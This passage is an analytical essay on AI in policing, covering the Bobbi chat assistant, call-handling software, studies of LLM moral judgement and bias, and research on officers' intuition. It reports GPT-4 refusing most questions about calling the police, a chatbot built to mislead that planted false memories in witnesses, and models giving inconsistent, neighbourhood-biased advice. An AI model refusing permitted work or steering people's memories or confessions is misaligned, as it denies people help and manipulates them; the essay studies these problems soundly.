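Police forces already let chat assistants talk to the public. Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched theirs, Bobbi, in November 2025 to answer non-emergency questions. A spokesman said it will "interact with you like a human, but is entirely automated", according to a report by Rigley for the radio station LBC.

The fullest description comes from the company that sells the underlying software, in Salesforce's *Agentic case handling speeds nonemergency response for Thames Valley Police*. Bobbi answers from 91 articles that the forces have approved and keeps each reply under 350 words. It also checks every message for keywords and other signs of vulnerability, such as hints of domestic abuse. If it detects any, several things happen:

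- Bobbi opens a case and marks it for staff with a yellow warning sign.
- Its replies take on a more empathetic tone, with reassurance and sources of confidential help.
- It offers the person a live chat with a trained operator.
- The operator receives the whole conversation, a summary and the signs of risk, so the person need not tell the story again.

One evening a 16-year-old boy used Bobbi while his father was making threats at home. He could not risk anyone overhearing a phone call, so he typed. Bobbi offered him an operator, who sent officers to the house. The silence of a text chat probably helped him as much as the AI did, and a chat line to a human operator would have been just as quiet. In another case, it may have mattered that Bobbi was a machine. According to Salesforce, a woman worried about her son's problems at school had not wanted to bother the police by phoning, but felt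 able to ask Bobbi.

Salesforce reports that Bobbi identifies about two possible cases of violence against women and girls each day. It does not report how many Bobbi misses, which is the figure that matters most for safety. The other numbers are hard to reconcile. Salesforce says on one page that Bobbi resolves 75 per cent of conversations without staff, and on another that it resolves 45 per cent. Both pages give a load of around 200 conversations a day, which would add up to 10,000 in less than two months, yet Isle of Wight Radio's *Police AI Assistant Shortlisted For National Innovation Award* (2026) gives the total in October 2026 as just over 10,000. "Resolved" is also ambiguous, because it could include conversations in which a frightened person gave up and closed the window.

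Essex Police (2026) tell users in advance that the force's version of Bobbi is an AI, and state that it makes no policing decisions. Bobbi does not decide on arrests or charges, but it does help to decide who gets a human operator's attention, because a conversation that raises no warning may never reach one.

*AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, a British government announcement from August 2026, describes software that answers calls to the police non-emergency number and redirects those meant for a council or another service. Fifteen forces have piloted it. Callers hear the software's interpretation of their problem and can reject it or ask for a person. If the interpretation is uncertain, the software passes the call to the police. These safeguards are sensible, and they don't require the software to recognise emotion.

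They work less well for a caller who cannot speak freely. The announcement lists late pizza deliveries among the ridiculous reasons people phone the police. In 2019 a woman in Oregon, Ohio, rang 911 and asked for a pizza. The dispatcher first told her she had the wrong number, then heard that something was wrong, realised she was reporting violence in front of the man responsible, and sent officers. A system that looks for keywords related to abuse would have missed the call because she talked only about pizza.

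Other forces are taking a similar approach. Staffordshire's system checks calls for signs of risk and transfers callers who show them to trained staff, according to eWeek's *How AI Is Reshaping Police Call Handling in the UK*. CBS News' *Boulder police to roll out AI assistant to handle non-emergency calls* describes a demonstration in which the program transferred a mock call about a wild animal once the situation became dangerous. That was an easy case because the caller described the danger aloud.

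National standards are still to come. In May 2026 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told parliament that a new centre, PoliceAI, would test police chatbots and help forces protect vulnerable users (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026). The government does not currently support police using AI to answer 999 calls, according to its factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

### Can a machine interview a witness?

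Brandon May told Gibbons that AI lacks the intuition, emotional intelligence and judgement that interviewing needs. He was particularly worried about generative AI, which includes language models.

His point about emotional intelligence is too broad. Current models do well on written tests of it, and people can find them more empathetic than professional canvassers. He also mentions intuition, but it can hurt as well as help, because a hunch that a suspect is lying can lead an interviewer to stop listening. Since the 1990s, British police have taught a method called PEACE, partly to prevent this. The interviewer prepares, explains what will happen, asks for a free account before challenging it, closes the interview properly and evaluates the result. A language model could help with much of that by suggesting open questions or flagging answers that conflict.

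A better reason to keep AI from running the interview is the risk to the witness's memory. In 2024, Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a film of a crime and then questioned them in different ways, sometimes with deliberately misleading questions. A chatbot that asked misleading questions and confirmed the answers produced about 1.7 times as many false memories as a written survey with the same questions. The researchers designed the chatbot to mislead, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary one would, but it does show that a responsive machine can damage a witness's memory more than a written survey can.

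Persuasiveness makes this worse. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to how much participants felt the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). In a police interview, a persuasive system could lead a tired suspect to confess to something he did not do.

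So May's conclusion is stronger than his reason for it. A machine could be fluent, patient and apparently kind, and still be unsafe to leave alone with a vulnerable witness. We don't know whether it could build enough trust for a traumatised person to talk. Some people might find it easier to tell a machine, as the woman who wrote to Bobbi did, and others might be insulted that the police had not sent a person.

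### A trial with real callers

Researchers could learn more from police chat lines by randomly assigning each new conversation to an assistant like Bobbi or to a trained operator. For safety, another operator would watch every conversation with the assistant and step in when someone needed help. The researchers would record whether the assistant had raised a warning before the operator stepped in. Afterwards, reviewers who did not know what the assistant had flagged would read the transcripts and check police records to establish who had been at risk.

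The main measure should be how many people at risk each arrangement missed, followed by how long the others waited for a person. Researchers would also record who broke off the conversation, who came to harm in the following month and, where it was safe to ask, how frightened people felt before and after. Satisfaction scores, such as Bobbi's average of 4.6 out of 5, can't replace these measures because someone can like a reply and still be in danger when she closes the chat.

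Such a trial would take patience. Suppose operators miss 5 per cent of people at risk and the machine misses 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 431

people at risk. If they make up one conversation in a hundred, the trial needs roughly 86,000 conversations, or about 14 months at 200 a day. Several forces could share the work, and the answer would be worth having before they let the machine handle more of these conversations by itself.

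Roadside stops would need a separate trial from chat, because the driver can see who is talking to him. Researchers could give officers on randomly chosen shifts an earpiece through which a system suggests what to say, and compare how often stops end in force, injury or a missed illness with and without it. The officer would still decide whether to use the words. If the suggestions were good, officers should give more drivers a written note or some sugar and grab fewer of them.

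## Can current systems make moral judgements?

Suppose the officer has worked out that the driver is ill and has calmed him a little. She still has to decide whether to take his keys, whether he may refuse an ambulance, and how much force she can use if he tries to drive away. These are moral judgements, because her duties conflict and she may have to defend her choices afterwards.

People who ask whether a machine can make moral judgements may be asking whether people approve of its answers, whether it answers consistently and for relevant reasons, or whether it is an agent that can take responsibility for what it does. Much of the dispute comes from confusing these questions. Some researchers report that people prefer a language model's moral advice to an ethicist's, while some philosophers hold that no machine can recognise a duty. Both could be right, because the preference shows only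 that people liked the advice.

### Advice that people approve of

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral problems in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. In an earlier draft, quoted in Scientific American, Dillion and colleagues wrote that models had in some respects "achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title refers only to perceived expertise, which is closer to what the ratings measured.

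Experts may be no better than other people at telling a model's moral advice from a human ethicist's. Knowledge at Wharton describes a comparison that used 20 of Appiah's columns and an older model, GPT-4, prompted to imitate his style. One group of judges was made up of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, and the others were business students and people recruited online. None of the groups could tell the model's advice from Appiah's.

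Style also affects the ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university students. In response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributed this apparent superiority to the model's writing style. The Wharton result fits that explanation, since the model did not stand out once it wrote like Appiah, although Appiah is also much harder to outperform than a student.

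Approval is a weak guide to police decisions, because people can approve of something unjust. Residents might applaud an officer who keeps moving a homeless man on without a lawful reason. Also, someone has already chosen the facts in the letters to Appiah, as in the written tests of emotion. Ratings are more useful for tasks where the reader's reaction matters a great deal, such as drafting a letter that tells a victim why the police have closed her case.

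### The same dilemma in different words

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When the benefits of an action conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to favour doing nothing, than the people did.

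In a second experiment, most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no". A model with this bias might advise an officer against forcing the car door if she asks "Should I force it?", and against waiting if she asks "Should I hold off?". The models showed both biases again on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. PsyPost notes that the human participants showed neither bias on those dilemmas.

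Testers can detect when the wording of a question determines a model's advice, even if they don't know the right answer to any of the dilemmas. Suppose that, across the same 100 cases, a model's answer is yes to "Should I force the door?" in 30 and yes to "Should I leave it shut?" in 40. Its answer to both questions must then be no in at least 100 − 30 − 40 = 30 cases. In each of those, the advice depended on which question the officer asked.

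Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, and concluded that it probably caused the biases. 404 Media quotes their warning that the intuitions of ordinary people and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". But better fine-tuning might remove biases that fine-tuning introduced, so these results are poor evidence that machines can never judge consistently. The models tested are also older than those of late 2026, which may be more or less biased.

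*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Advice can also change when a model is updated. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning that it was more likely to recommend sacrificing one person to save several. A police force that installed an update could therefore change how its software weighs one person's rights against public safety without anyone at the force deciding to.

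The advice may also depend on who is involved. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, such as race or sex. All nine showed significant biases, but they did not all favour the same groups. A force would have to test the model it meant to buy, because a good result for one model is only weak evidence that another would do well.

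### Moral performance and moral competence

Even a model that always gives the same good answer might give it for a bad reason. Haas and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), therefore borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, and competence, which is the underlying knowledge. In ethics, a system performs well if its answers are acceptable, and it is competent if it produces them for morally appropriate reasons.

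Haas and colleagues worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, which they call the facsimile problem in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026). They also worry that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. It might stress the driver's liberty in response to a defence lawyer's wording of the question, and the danger he poses in response to a road safety campaigner's. A person can also argue both sides, but has to settle on one before acting.

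*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues that correctly predicting people's moral verdicts is not enough. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions, for example, would also predict their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. The study therefore scored five parts of moral reasoning separately: finding the relevant features of a case, weighing them, saying why they matter, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing what information is missing. On the usual tidy cases, six models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics. Several models did significantly worse than people when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details, and a roadside stop is much more like these cases than the tidy ones.

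*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that recent papers have overstated how badly models reason. People often mark moral reasoning against a rubric, a list of the considerations a good answer should cover. Leading models wrote rubrics that included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the human ones. The paper argues that open-ended questions don't bring out everything a model can contribute. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests eight models on variations of 1,000 short cases. It is also optimistic, although altering the cases changed how many relevant features the models listed.

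Both sides could be right. A model may be able to list nearly every consideration when asked for a list, but still leave some out when asked what to do. That would be the moral version of the car wash problem, where the model had the facts but did not use them. A police assistant could therefore list the considerations before giving any advice. But a list doesn't show how much each consideration should count, and the hard part of the officer's decision is judging how much force the danger to other people justifies.

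Some researchers assess a model's moral competence by checking whether its choices are consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether they are transitive, so a system that puts safety above dignity and dignity above speed should also put safety above speed. If it doesn't, it has no settled ranking to apply. Passing the test would not be enough to show competence, because an officer who always put speed above human life would also pass.

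### Should the police be called?

The study closest to policing is now dated because it used models from early 2024. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet on real videos from Amazon Ring doorbell and home security cameras, which owners had shared publicly on an app called Neighbors. The study used 928 videos from 2019, chosen from the areas around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. Each was under a minute long and showed one person.

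At least two paid annotators watched each video and recorded what the person was doing, and a third settled any disagreement. They labelled about 39 per cent of the videos as showing a theft or an attempted or actual break-in. In the rest, someone waited at the door, left, or talked to the resident. Jain and colleagues gave each model up to ten frames from a video and asked two separate questions: "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?" They asked each question three times per video, which gave 2,784 answers to each question from each model.

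| Share of answers that were "yes" | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime is happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Call the police (all videos) | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Call the police (annotators saw a crime) | 39% | 58% | 47% |
| Call the police (annotators saw no crime) | 12% | 38% | 43% |

The figures for GPT-4 leave out its refusals. It refused to answer the police question 2,246 times, so its results on that question come from only 257 videos. Claude's recommendations were only very weakly related to whether the annotators had seen a crime. Gemini recommended calling the police 1,284 times without once stating that a crime was happening.

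A model that sees no crime but recommends calling the police is not always contradicting itself. The woman who reported the drifting car was right to phone, whether or not the driver had committed an offence. Gemini's answers about crime were also mostly ambiguous, and uncertainty can be a good reason to call. A more serious problem is that a model could describe the same pictures in incompatible ways. In one video, the annotators saw a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door. When asked whether a crime was happening, GPT-4 described a person standing near the door with some papers and no sign of criminal activity. When asked whether to call the police, it described someone lingering suspiciously and going through what looked like another person's mail. An officer who asked only whether to send a car would have received only the suspicious description.

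The models also disagreed. Claude and GPT-4 gave different types of answer for about 77 per cent of the videos. After Jain and colleagues allowed for other factors, all three models were 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police for videos filmed at night. Activity, time of day, the person's appearance and the neighbourhood together explained between 10 and 37 per cent of the variation in recommendations, depending on the model.

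Nobody told the models where the videos came from, but their recommendations still varied with the neighbourhood. With other factors held constant, GPT-4 was about 3 percentage points less likely to recommend calling the police for each 10-point increase in the share of white residents, and Gemini was 1.6 points less likely. Claude's fall was smaller and could have been due to chance. But when the annotators had seen a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police in 65 per cent of answers for mostly white neighbourhoods and 52 per cent for other neighbourhoods. The two results are compatible because the first covers all the videos and adjusts for other differences between them. The study is therefore better evidence that the neighbourhood mattered than of which residents were worse off, since people in a minority neighbourhood could be harmed by too much suspicion or too little help.

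GPT-4 also mentioned delivery workers more often in mostly white areas, while Gemini used phrases such as "casing the property" more often in other areas. Skin tone had much less effect than the neighbourhood, perhaps because developers had already worked on that bias. Researchers can test a scoring model by changing one detail in a record, but they can't easily change just one detail in a picture of a street. Anything in the picture that suggests who lives there may also indicate income, house prices and much else.

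Jain and colleagues did not ask people the police question, so their study cannot show that residents would have been more consistent. The annotators also saw the whole video, while the models saw only selected frames. Newer models may handle both questions better, particularly those that work through the facts before answering. Researchers could test this by showing current models the same videos and asking the two questions both separately and in one conversation. If the contradictions disappeared only when the questions were asked together, a police force would know not to ask about sending a car without asking the other question too.

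### Can morality be written as rules?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, give two reasons for objecting to weapons that choose their own targets, and both could apply to police robots. Their first argument is roughly this:

1. No list of rules captures everything that morality requires, so people need judgement to apply moral principles.
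2. A machine can only follow a list of rules.
3. So a machine cannot make moral judgements as people do.

The first premise has wide support. Purves and colleagues point out that even John Stuart Mill, who thought morality had a single basic principle, wrote that rules of conduct always need exceptions. Learned systems cast doubt on the second premise, as they did on Dreyfus's argument about relevance, because nobody has to write the rules for them. A language model learns from text that includes millions of arguments about particular moral cases. The model runs on exact arithmetic, but none of it is a moral rule, such as one for when an officer may drag someone out of a car.

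An earlier program, MedEthEx, also learned from cases, but much more narrowly. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a medical ethicist scored how strongly each of four duties applied in a case and then chose the right response. The program used her choices to work out a procedure for new cases. It needed a single definite answer to each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A language model learns from people who disagree about almost everything, which exposes it to a wider range of moral views but makes it unclear whose morality it has learned.

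Miller raises an objection that learning does not answer so easily. He holds that robots cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence or justice, and can only respond to physical stand-ins for them. An army might tell a robot not to fire at anyone without a weapon or a certain uniform. That rule could work against uniformed soldiers, but not against spies, who hide what they are and change their habits once they know what the robot looks for. A police robot might use two ignored orders as a stand-in for defiance, and would then mistake a deaf driver for a defiant one.

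A language model learns how people use words like "cruel" and "unfair", so it is not limited to stand-ins that an engineer chose. At the roadside, however, it would still have to choose the right word for what the camera shows. When Claude described someone at a front door at night as "lurking", that description already contained most of the moral judgement.

### Safety, dignity and proportion

Miller also argues that moral principles depend on one another, so a stand-in for any single principle is not enough. With the silent driver, for example, the officer must protect other people, and the driver too if he is ill. She must respect his dignity, which includes telling him what is happening and not treating him as a criminal without reason. Any force she uses must be necessary and proportionate to the harm it prevents.

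At first the driver's engine is running and the road ahead is clear. He could kill someone if he drives off, so the officer may be justified in gripping his arm while she takes the keys. Then a second patrol car blocks his car. He can no longer drive away, so the same grip is now hard to justify, although nothing about him has changed.

A minute later he slumps against the door. Breaking the window because he ignored an order would have been far out of proportion, but it may now be the only way to save his life. To respect his dignity, she can tell him what she is doing even though he may not hear, keep the torch out of his eyes and leave the handcuffs on her belt.

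After some sugar he comes round and refuses an ambulance or any more help. He normally has the right to refuse treatment, but low blood sugar can leave someone too confused to decide. If he seems to understand his situation, she could respect his refusal but still not let him drive. This protects other road users and leaves the decision about his own body to him. If he still seems confused, his refusal may not be a real decision, so letting him walk away would not necessarily respect his wishes.

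A good test of a model's judgement would change one fact at a time. Its advice on force should change if the patrol car blocks the road, but not if the driver has an old van instead of a new Mercedes. Testers would also have to check for omission bias, in this case a tendency to wait, because waiting would help the deaf driver but might kill the diabetic.

### Acting for the right reasons

The second argument from Purves and colleagues would apply even to a machine that passed every such test. They imagine a racist soldier who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but attacks only legitimate targets. He does what a decent soldier would do, yet most people think there is something wrong with it. Purves and colleagues also think a police officer's intentions matter when we judge what she does on duty. An officer who lawfully stops a drunk driver, and is delighted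 because of the driver's race, has acted for a bad reason.

A machine has no hatred, but Purves and colleagues argue that the kind they have in mind cannot act for good reasons either. To act for a reason, someone has to take a fact as counting in favour of the action, for example by believing that it does. They argue that such a machine cannot do this, so it resembles a sociopath who follows the laws of war without feeling their moral force. They would object to a policy of sending sociopaths to fight, even if the sociopaths behaved well.

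Learned systems are a weaker objection to this argument than to the one about rules. A language model's advice can change when someone mentions that the driver is deaf, but whether the model takes his deafness as a reason is a dispute about the nature of belief, which a better test score will not resolve.

Miller reaches a similar conclusion through what he calls care, a mixture of moral beliefs, intentions and emotions that motivates someone to act. He uses Kant's distinction between complying with a moral rule and acting for the sake of it. A robot that never kills complies with the rule against killing, but it does not act for the sake of that rule. Miller adds that a robot cannot justify its conduct to an authority, so it cannot be accountable in an institutional role. A language model can write a justification, but GPT-4's two accounts of the visitor show why a fluent explanation is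 not the same as answering for a decision. An officer who tells an inquiry why she broke the window can also regret it and accept that she owes the driver an apology.

Miller says he is discussing existing robots and their near successors, because nobody can yet test claims about later ones. His claim that robots are "constitutively unable" to perform morally significant joint actions is therefore more cautious than it sounds. His examples include robots that lift pianos and a sentry gun on the Korean border, which are much simpler than current language models.

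The usual reply is that outcomes matter more than motives. If a machine would save more diabetics and injure fewer drivers than officers do, it would be hard to tell victims' families that the police had rejected it because it did not care. Purves and colleagues partly accept this. They think that not acting for the right reasons is a real objection to such machines, but that a large enough moral improvement could outweigh it. They also accept that their objection, awkwardly, applies to a smart landmine that can recognise civilians but not to an ordinary one that kills whoever steps on it. They would still count the smart mine's ability to spare civilians in its favour.

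Motives also matter partly because they predict what someone will do next. The racist officer behaved properly this time, but she is likely to treat a sober driver badly when nobody is watching. A machine that gave the right answer because of the neighbourhood would be unreliable in the same way. This part of the worry is about consistency, which people can test. The rest is about whether the driver is owed treatment by someone who can care what happens to him, even if a machine would treat him just as well.

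The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would need to make the same moral distinctions as soldiers and respond appropriately when people blame them. A police robot that changed its behaviour after a complaint would be better than one that didn't. But a robot that responds to blame does not necessarily deserve it, and who should bear the blame for its mistakes is a separate question.

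### What evidence would change minds

Doubts about whether models reason morally should weaken if new models keep giving sound advice on real, untidy incidents, regardless of wording or neighbourhood, and change it when a relevant fact changes. People who trust the models because readers like their advice should reconsider if officers who follow it do more harm than officers who don't, or if drivers feel humiliated by treatment that online raters admired.

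Purves and colleagues would respond differently to results like these. They could accept a particular machine, since a large enough benefit can outweigh their objection, but the results would give them no reason to drop the objection itself. That leaves open how large the benefit must be. If a machine would injure 9 drivers in every 10,000 stops and officers would injure 10, someone who cares only about outcomes would choose the machine, while someone who thinks motives matter might keep the officers. If the machine would injure only 1, the second person would have to explain why the officers' motives are worth nine more injured drivers.

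## How good is officers' intuition?

The case for leaving police decisions to officers depends on their judgement being good. Much of that judgement is intuitive, because an officer with a few seconds to act cannot reason step by step. Intuitive expertise is judgement that is both fast and accurate, and it comes from long practice with feedback. A skilled hunch and a prejudiced one can feel the same to the officer, so an officer's confidence in a hunch doesn't show which kind it is.

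### How fire commanders decide

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of fire crews, who have no time to compare many plans. The researchers expected them to compare two. The commanders usually thought of only one, and it was usually good enough. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making:

1. The commander recognises the fire as a kind he has met before, and an action that suits that kind comes to mind.
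2. He imagines carrying it out in this building, to see whether anything would go wrong.
3. If nothing would, he goes ahead. Otherwise he changes the plan, and if he can't fix it he tries the next most plausible one.

The officer beside the car could decide in the same way. The driver's silence reminds her of drunks she has dealt with, and she thinks of repeating the order more loudly. She imagines doing it, realises it won't help if he cannot hear, and makes a turning gesture with her hand instead. But if she has only met drunk drivers, she may think of no other explanation and reach the wrong answer just as quickly.

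Klein admired experts, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting their errors. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to find out where they disagreed and discovered that they mostly didn't. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

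- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what is happening or about to happen.
- The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but at first couldn't explain how. When researchers questioned them closely about particular cases, the nurses identified signs that medical textbooks did not yet include. People who pick shares fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

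Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected the patients and made his predictions come true.

We can't tell from someone's confidence or rank whether they meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein found that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. An auditor, for example, may be excellent with accounts but poor at noticing fraud. We can therefore infer little about an officer's intuition from her twenty years of service unless we know which task she is doing.

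### Which police tasks meet the conditions

The ratings below are inferences from how police work goes, and for most of these tasks nobody has measured them directly.

| Task | Are there reliable cues? | Does the officer learn whether she was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a drunk driver | Fairly good, but illness can look the same | Within minutes, if she uses a breath test |
| Noticing something out of place on a familiar street | Good for what is unusual, weaker for what is criminal | Only if she goes to look |
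| Calming a frightened person | Fairly good: voice, posture, movement | At once, though not whether another approach would have worked better |
| Handling an armed confrontation | Some, such as what the suspect's hands are doing | Yes, but real confrontations are rare |
| Grading an emergency call | Mixed, since callers may be mistaken | Only if someone passes on what the patrol found |
| Detecting a lie | Weak | Late, or never |
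| Picking out someone with a hidden weapon | Weak | Only for the people she searches |
| Predicting a further attack by a violent partner | Weak | Rarely |

Police work can also produce feedback like the typhoid doctor's. An officer who expects a driver to be hostile may shout at him. If he shouts back, she will think she read him correctly.

### What skilled officers do

Most of the evidence for police intuition comes from interviews and comparisons between officers. In *‘If something doesn’t look right, go find out why’*, Akinci and Sadler-Smith (2019) studied qualitatively how "peak performing" officers make decisions when they are first to reach an incident. They found that officers used intuition in two ways. In recognition-based intuition, the officer recognises what is happening and acts on it, much as the fire commanders did. In intuition-based inquiry, she feels that something is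 wrong and looks for the reason. Their model combines intuition and analysis in four successive stages: perceiving, knowing, enacting and closing.

A hunch is safer as a reason for the officer beside the car to investigate than as a reason to use force. If her unease is unfounded, tapping on the window or looking around the passenger seat wastes a few seconds, but dragging the driver out could break his arm. The study explains how successful officers use their hunches, but because it chose successful officers, it leaves out those who had equally strong feelings and were wrong.

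British police call this ability the "copper's nose". Emily Quin, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, interviewed officers about it for her doctorate and describes the results in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. When something was out of place, the officers' hearts sped up and their attention narrowed before they could say what was wrong. They started to think it through only after that. They admitted that the feeling could lead them "down the garden path". Some also sensed that their forces were uneasy about officers who were very good at this, because they might detect more crime than anyone had time to deal with.

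Quin thinks a good nose depends on feedback, reflection and a willingness to be wrong, which is close to Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Her theory still needs an empirical test. Interviews can show what the feeling is like, but to learn how often it is right, researchers would have to count the times officers had it and found nothing.

Comparing experienced officers with beginners gets a little closer to measuring skill. Suss and Boulton review such comparisons in *Expertise in Law Enforcement* and note that there is no agreed measure of police expertise. In one study, British firearms officers with at least ten years in the role and colleagues with three years or less described difficult armed confrontations. The experienced officers were better at classifying incidents, noticing anomalies and adapting when things changed, while the less experienced officers worked through events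 in sequence. In another, expert crime scene examiners paid more attention than novices to objects that could later serve as evidence.

Some of the research in their review concerns dealing with the public. Klein and his colleagues found that an officer's ability to build trust best predicted whether the officer could handle civilians without making them hostile. Seeing things from the other person's point of view helped officers build that trust, and the driver would benefit from both.

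*The general intervention model of policing* (Schade and Thielgen, 2025) divides the skills needed for such encounters into knowledge, processing and action. Processing includes noticing what is going on, controlling one's stress and reflecting on what one has done. Action means adjusting five things to the other person: the impression the officer makes, her distance, her timing, her language and the relationship between them. With the silent driver, she might step back, wait a little and use shorter sentences. Schade and Thielgen drew the model from a selective review of earlier research and offer it as a basis for later tests.

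They also give a reason to be cautious about officers' intuition. About 20 per cent of police operations centre on people with a mental illness, so officers get plenty of practice in dealing with them. But officers judge someone's state of mind intuitively, without a standard diagnostic test and often under stress, which leaves room for bias. An officer who leaves a confused man at a hospital may never hear what was wrong with him. Mistakes can be fatal. In 2024 German police shot 22 people dead, and press reports described 13 of them as mentally ill or in a severe personal crisis.

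Emergency call handlers rely on tacit knowledge too. *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making* warns designers not to assume that all the work they could spare a call handler is wasted effort. For instance, typing out a caller's words might make a handler notice that the story doesn't fit. The study offers a method for designing software and does not measure how often call handlers grade calls correctly.

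### When experience makes no difference

In *Should I stay or should I go*, Tejeiro, Shortland and colleagues (2024) tested whether experience changes the decisions officers make in a hurry. Their 156 participants were in the last week of training to become commissioned officers. About 87 of them (55.8 per cent) had already served in the police for 5 to 39 years. Everyone read three descriptions of ambiguous, urgent and life-threatening situations and chose what to do.

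In two of the three situations, people with police experience made the same choices as people without it. Their choices differed in the third, but the experienced officers had no clear favourite there either. They also gave shorter and simpler reasons. That would fit Klein's account, since someone who recognises a situation has less reasoning to report, but officers who had stopped thinking about their choices might also give such reasons.

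The situations had no agreed right answer, so these results don't show that experienced officers decide badly. Written descriptions also leave out the sights and sounds that officers use to recognise a situation. But the results make it harder to use experienced officers' answers as the standard for judging recruits or AI systems. If the experienced officers disagree with one another, testers need to know how each incident turned out.

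Shooting tests give mixed results too. Suss and Boulton cite simulations from the 1990s in which recruits survived more often than veterans and were better at holding fire when a suspect was harmless. The recruits' more recent training may explain the difference. But in a 2014 study, police and military participants passed more simulated scenarios than novices.

### Detecting lies

The evidence suggests that officers are not especially good at detecting lies, though many people expect them to be. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people had judged whether others were lying. These judgements were correct 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent, and people whose jobs involve detecting lies did no better than anyone else.

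Officers may be better at spotting lies when they watch real suspects, who have more to lose than volunteers in a laboratory. In 2004 Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull showed 99 British officers clips from real police interviews, and the officers judged about 65 per cent correctly. The more accurate officers tended to mention the suspect's story, while the less accurate ones mentioned popular signs of lying such as fidgeting and looking away.

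Even 65 per cent accuracy is too low for an officer to rely on. If she interviews 100 people, 20 of whom are lying, she will correctly suspect 13 liars (65 per cent of 20) and wrongly suspect 28 honest people (35 per cent of 80). More than two thirds of those she suspects will be telling the truth. Long practice may not help much, because she seldom finds out who was honest, and even a confession can mislead her, since innocent people sometimes confess. Language models have done no better at judging honesty from demeanour, so replacing officers with them for this task would gain nothing.

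### Stops that find nothing

Searches are easier to study because officers record whether they found anything. In *Precinct or prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) analysed three million stops in New York over five years, focusing on those where the officer suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. They used what was known before the search to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in each of these stops. In more than 40 per cent of the stops, the chance was below 1 per cent.

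In some stops, officers surely noticed something that isn't in the records. But Goel and colleagues based their estimates on what searches found, so if hunches based on such details had helped much, these stops would have produced more weapons.

Such poor results can still feel like skill. If an officer makes 100 stops, each with a 1 per cent chance of finding a weapon, she has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If she does, she will probably remember that stop for years and forget most of the others.

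Goel and colleagues also calculated that the 6 per cent of stops most likely to find a weapon would have recovered most of the weapons. This is a strong argument for using a model to check officers' reasons for a search, but a weaker one for letting a model choose whom to stop, because the records cover only people officers had already stopped.

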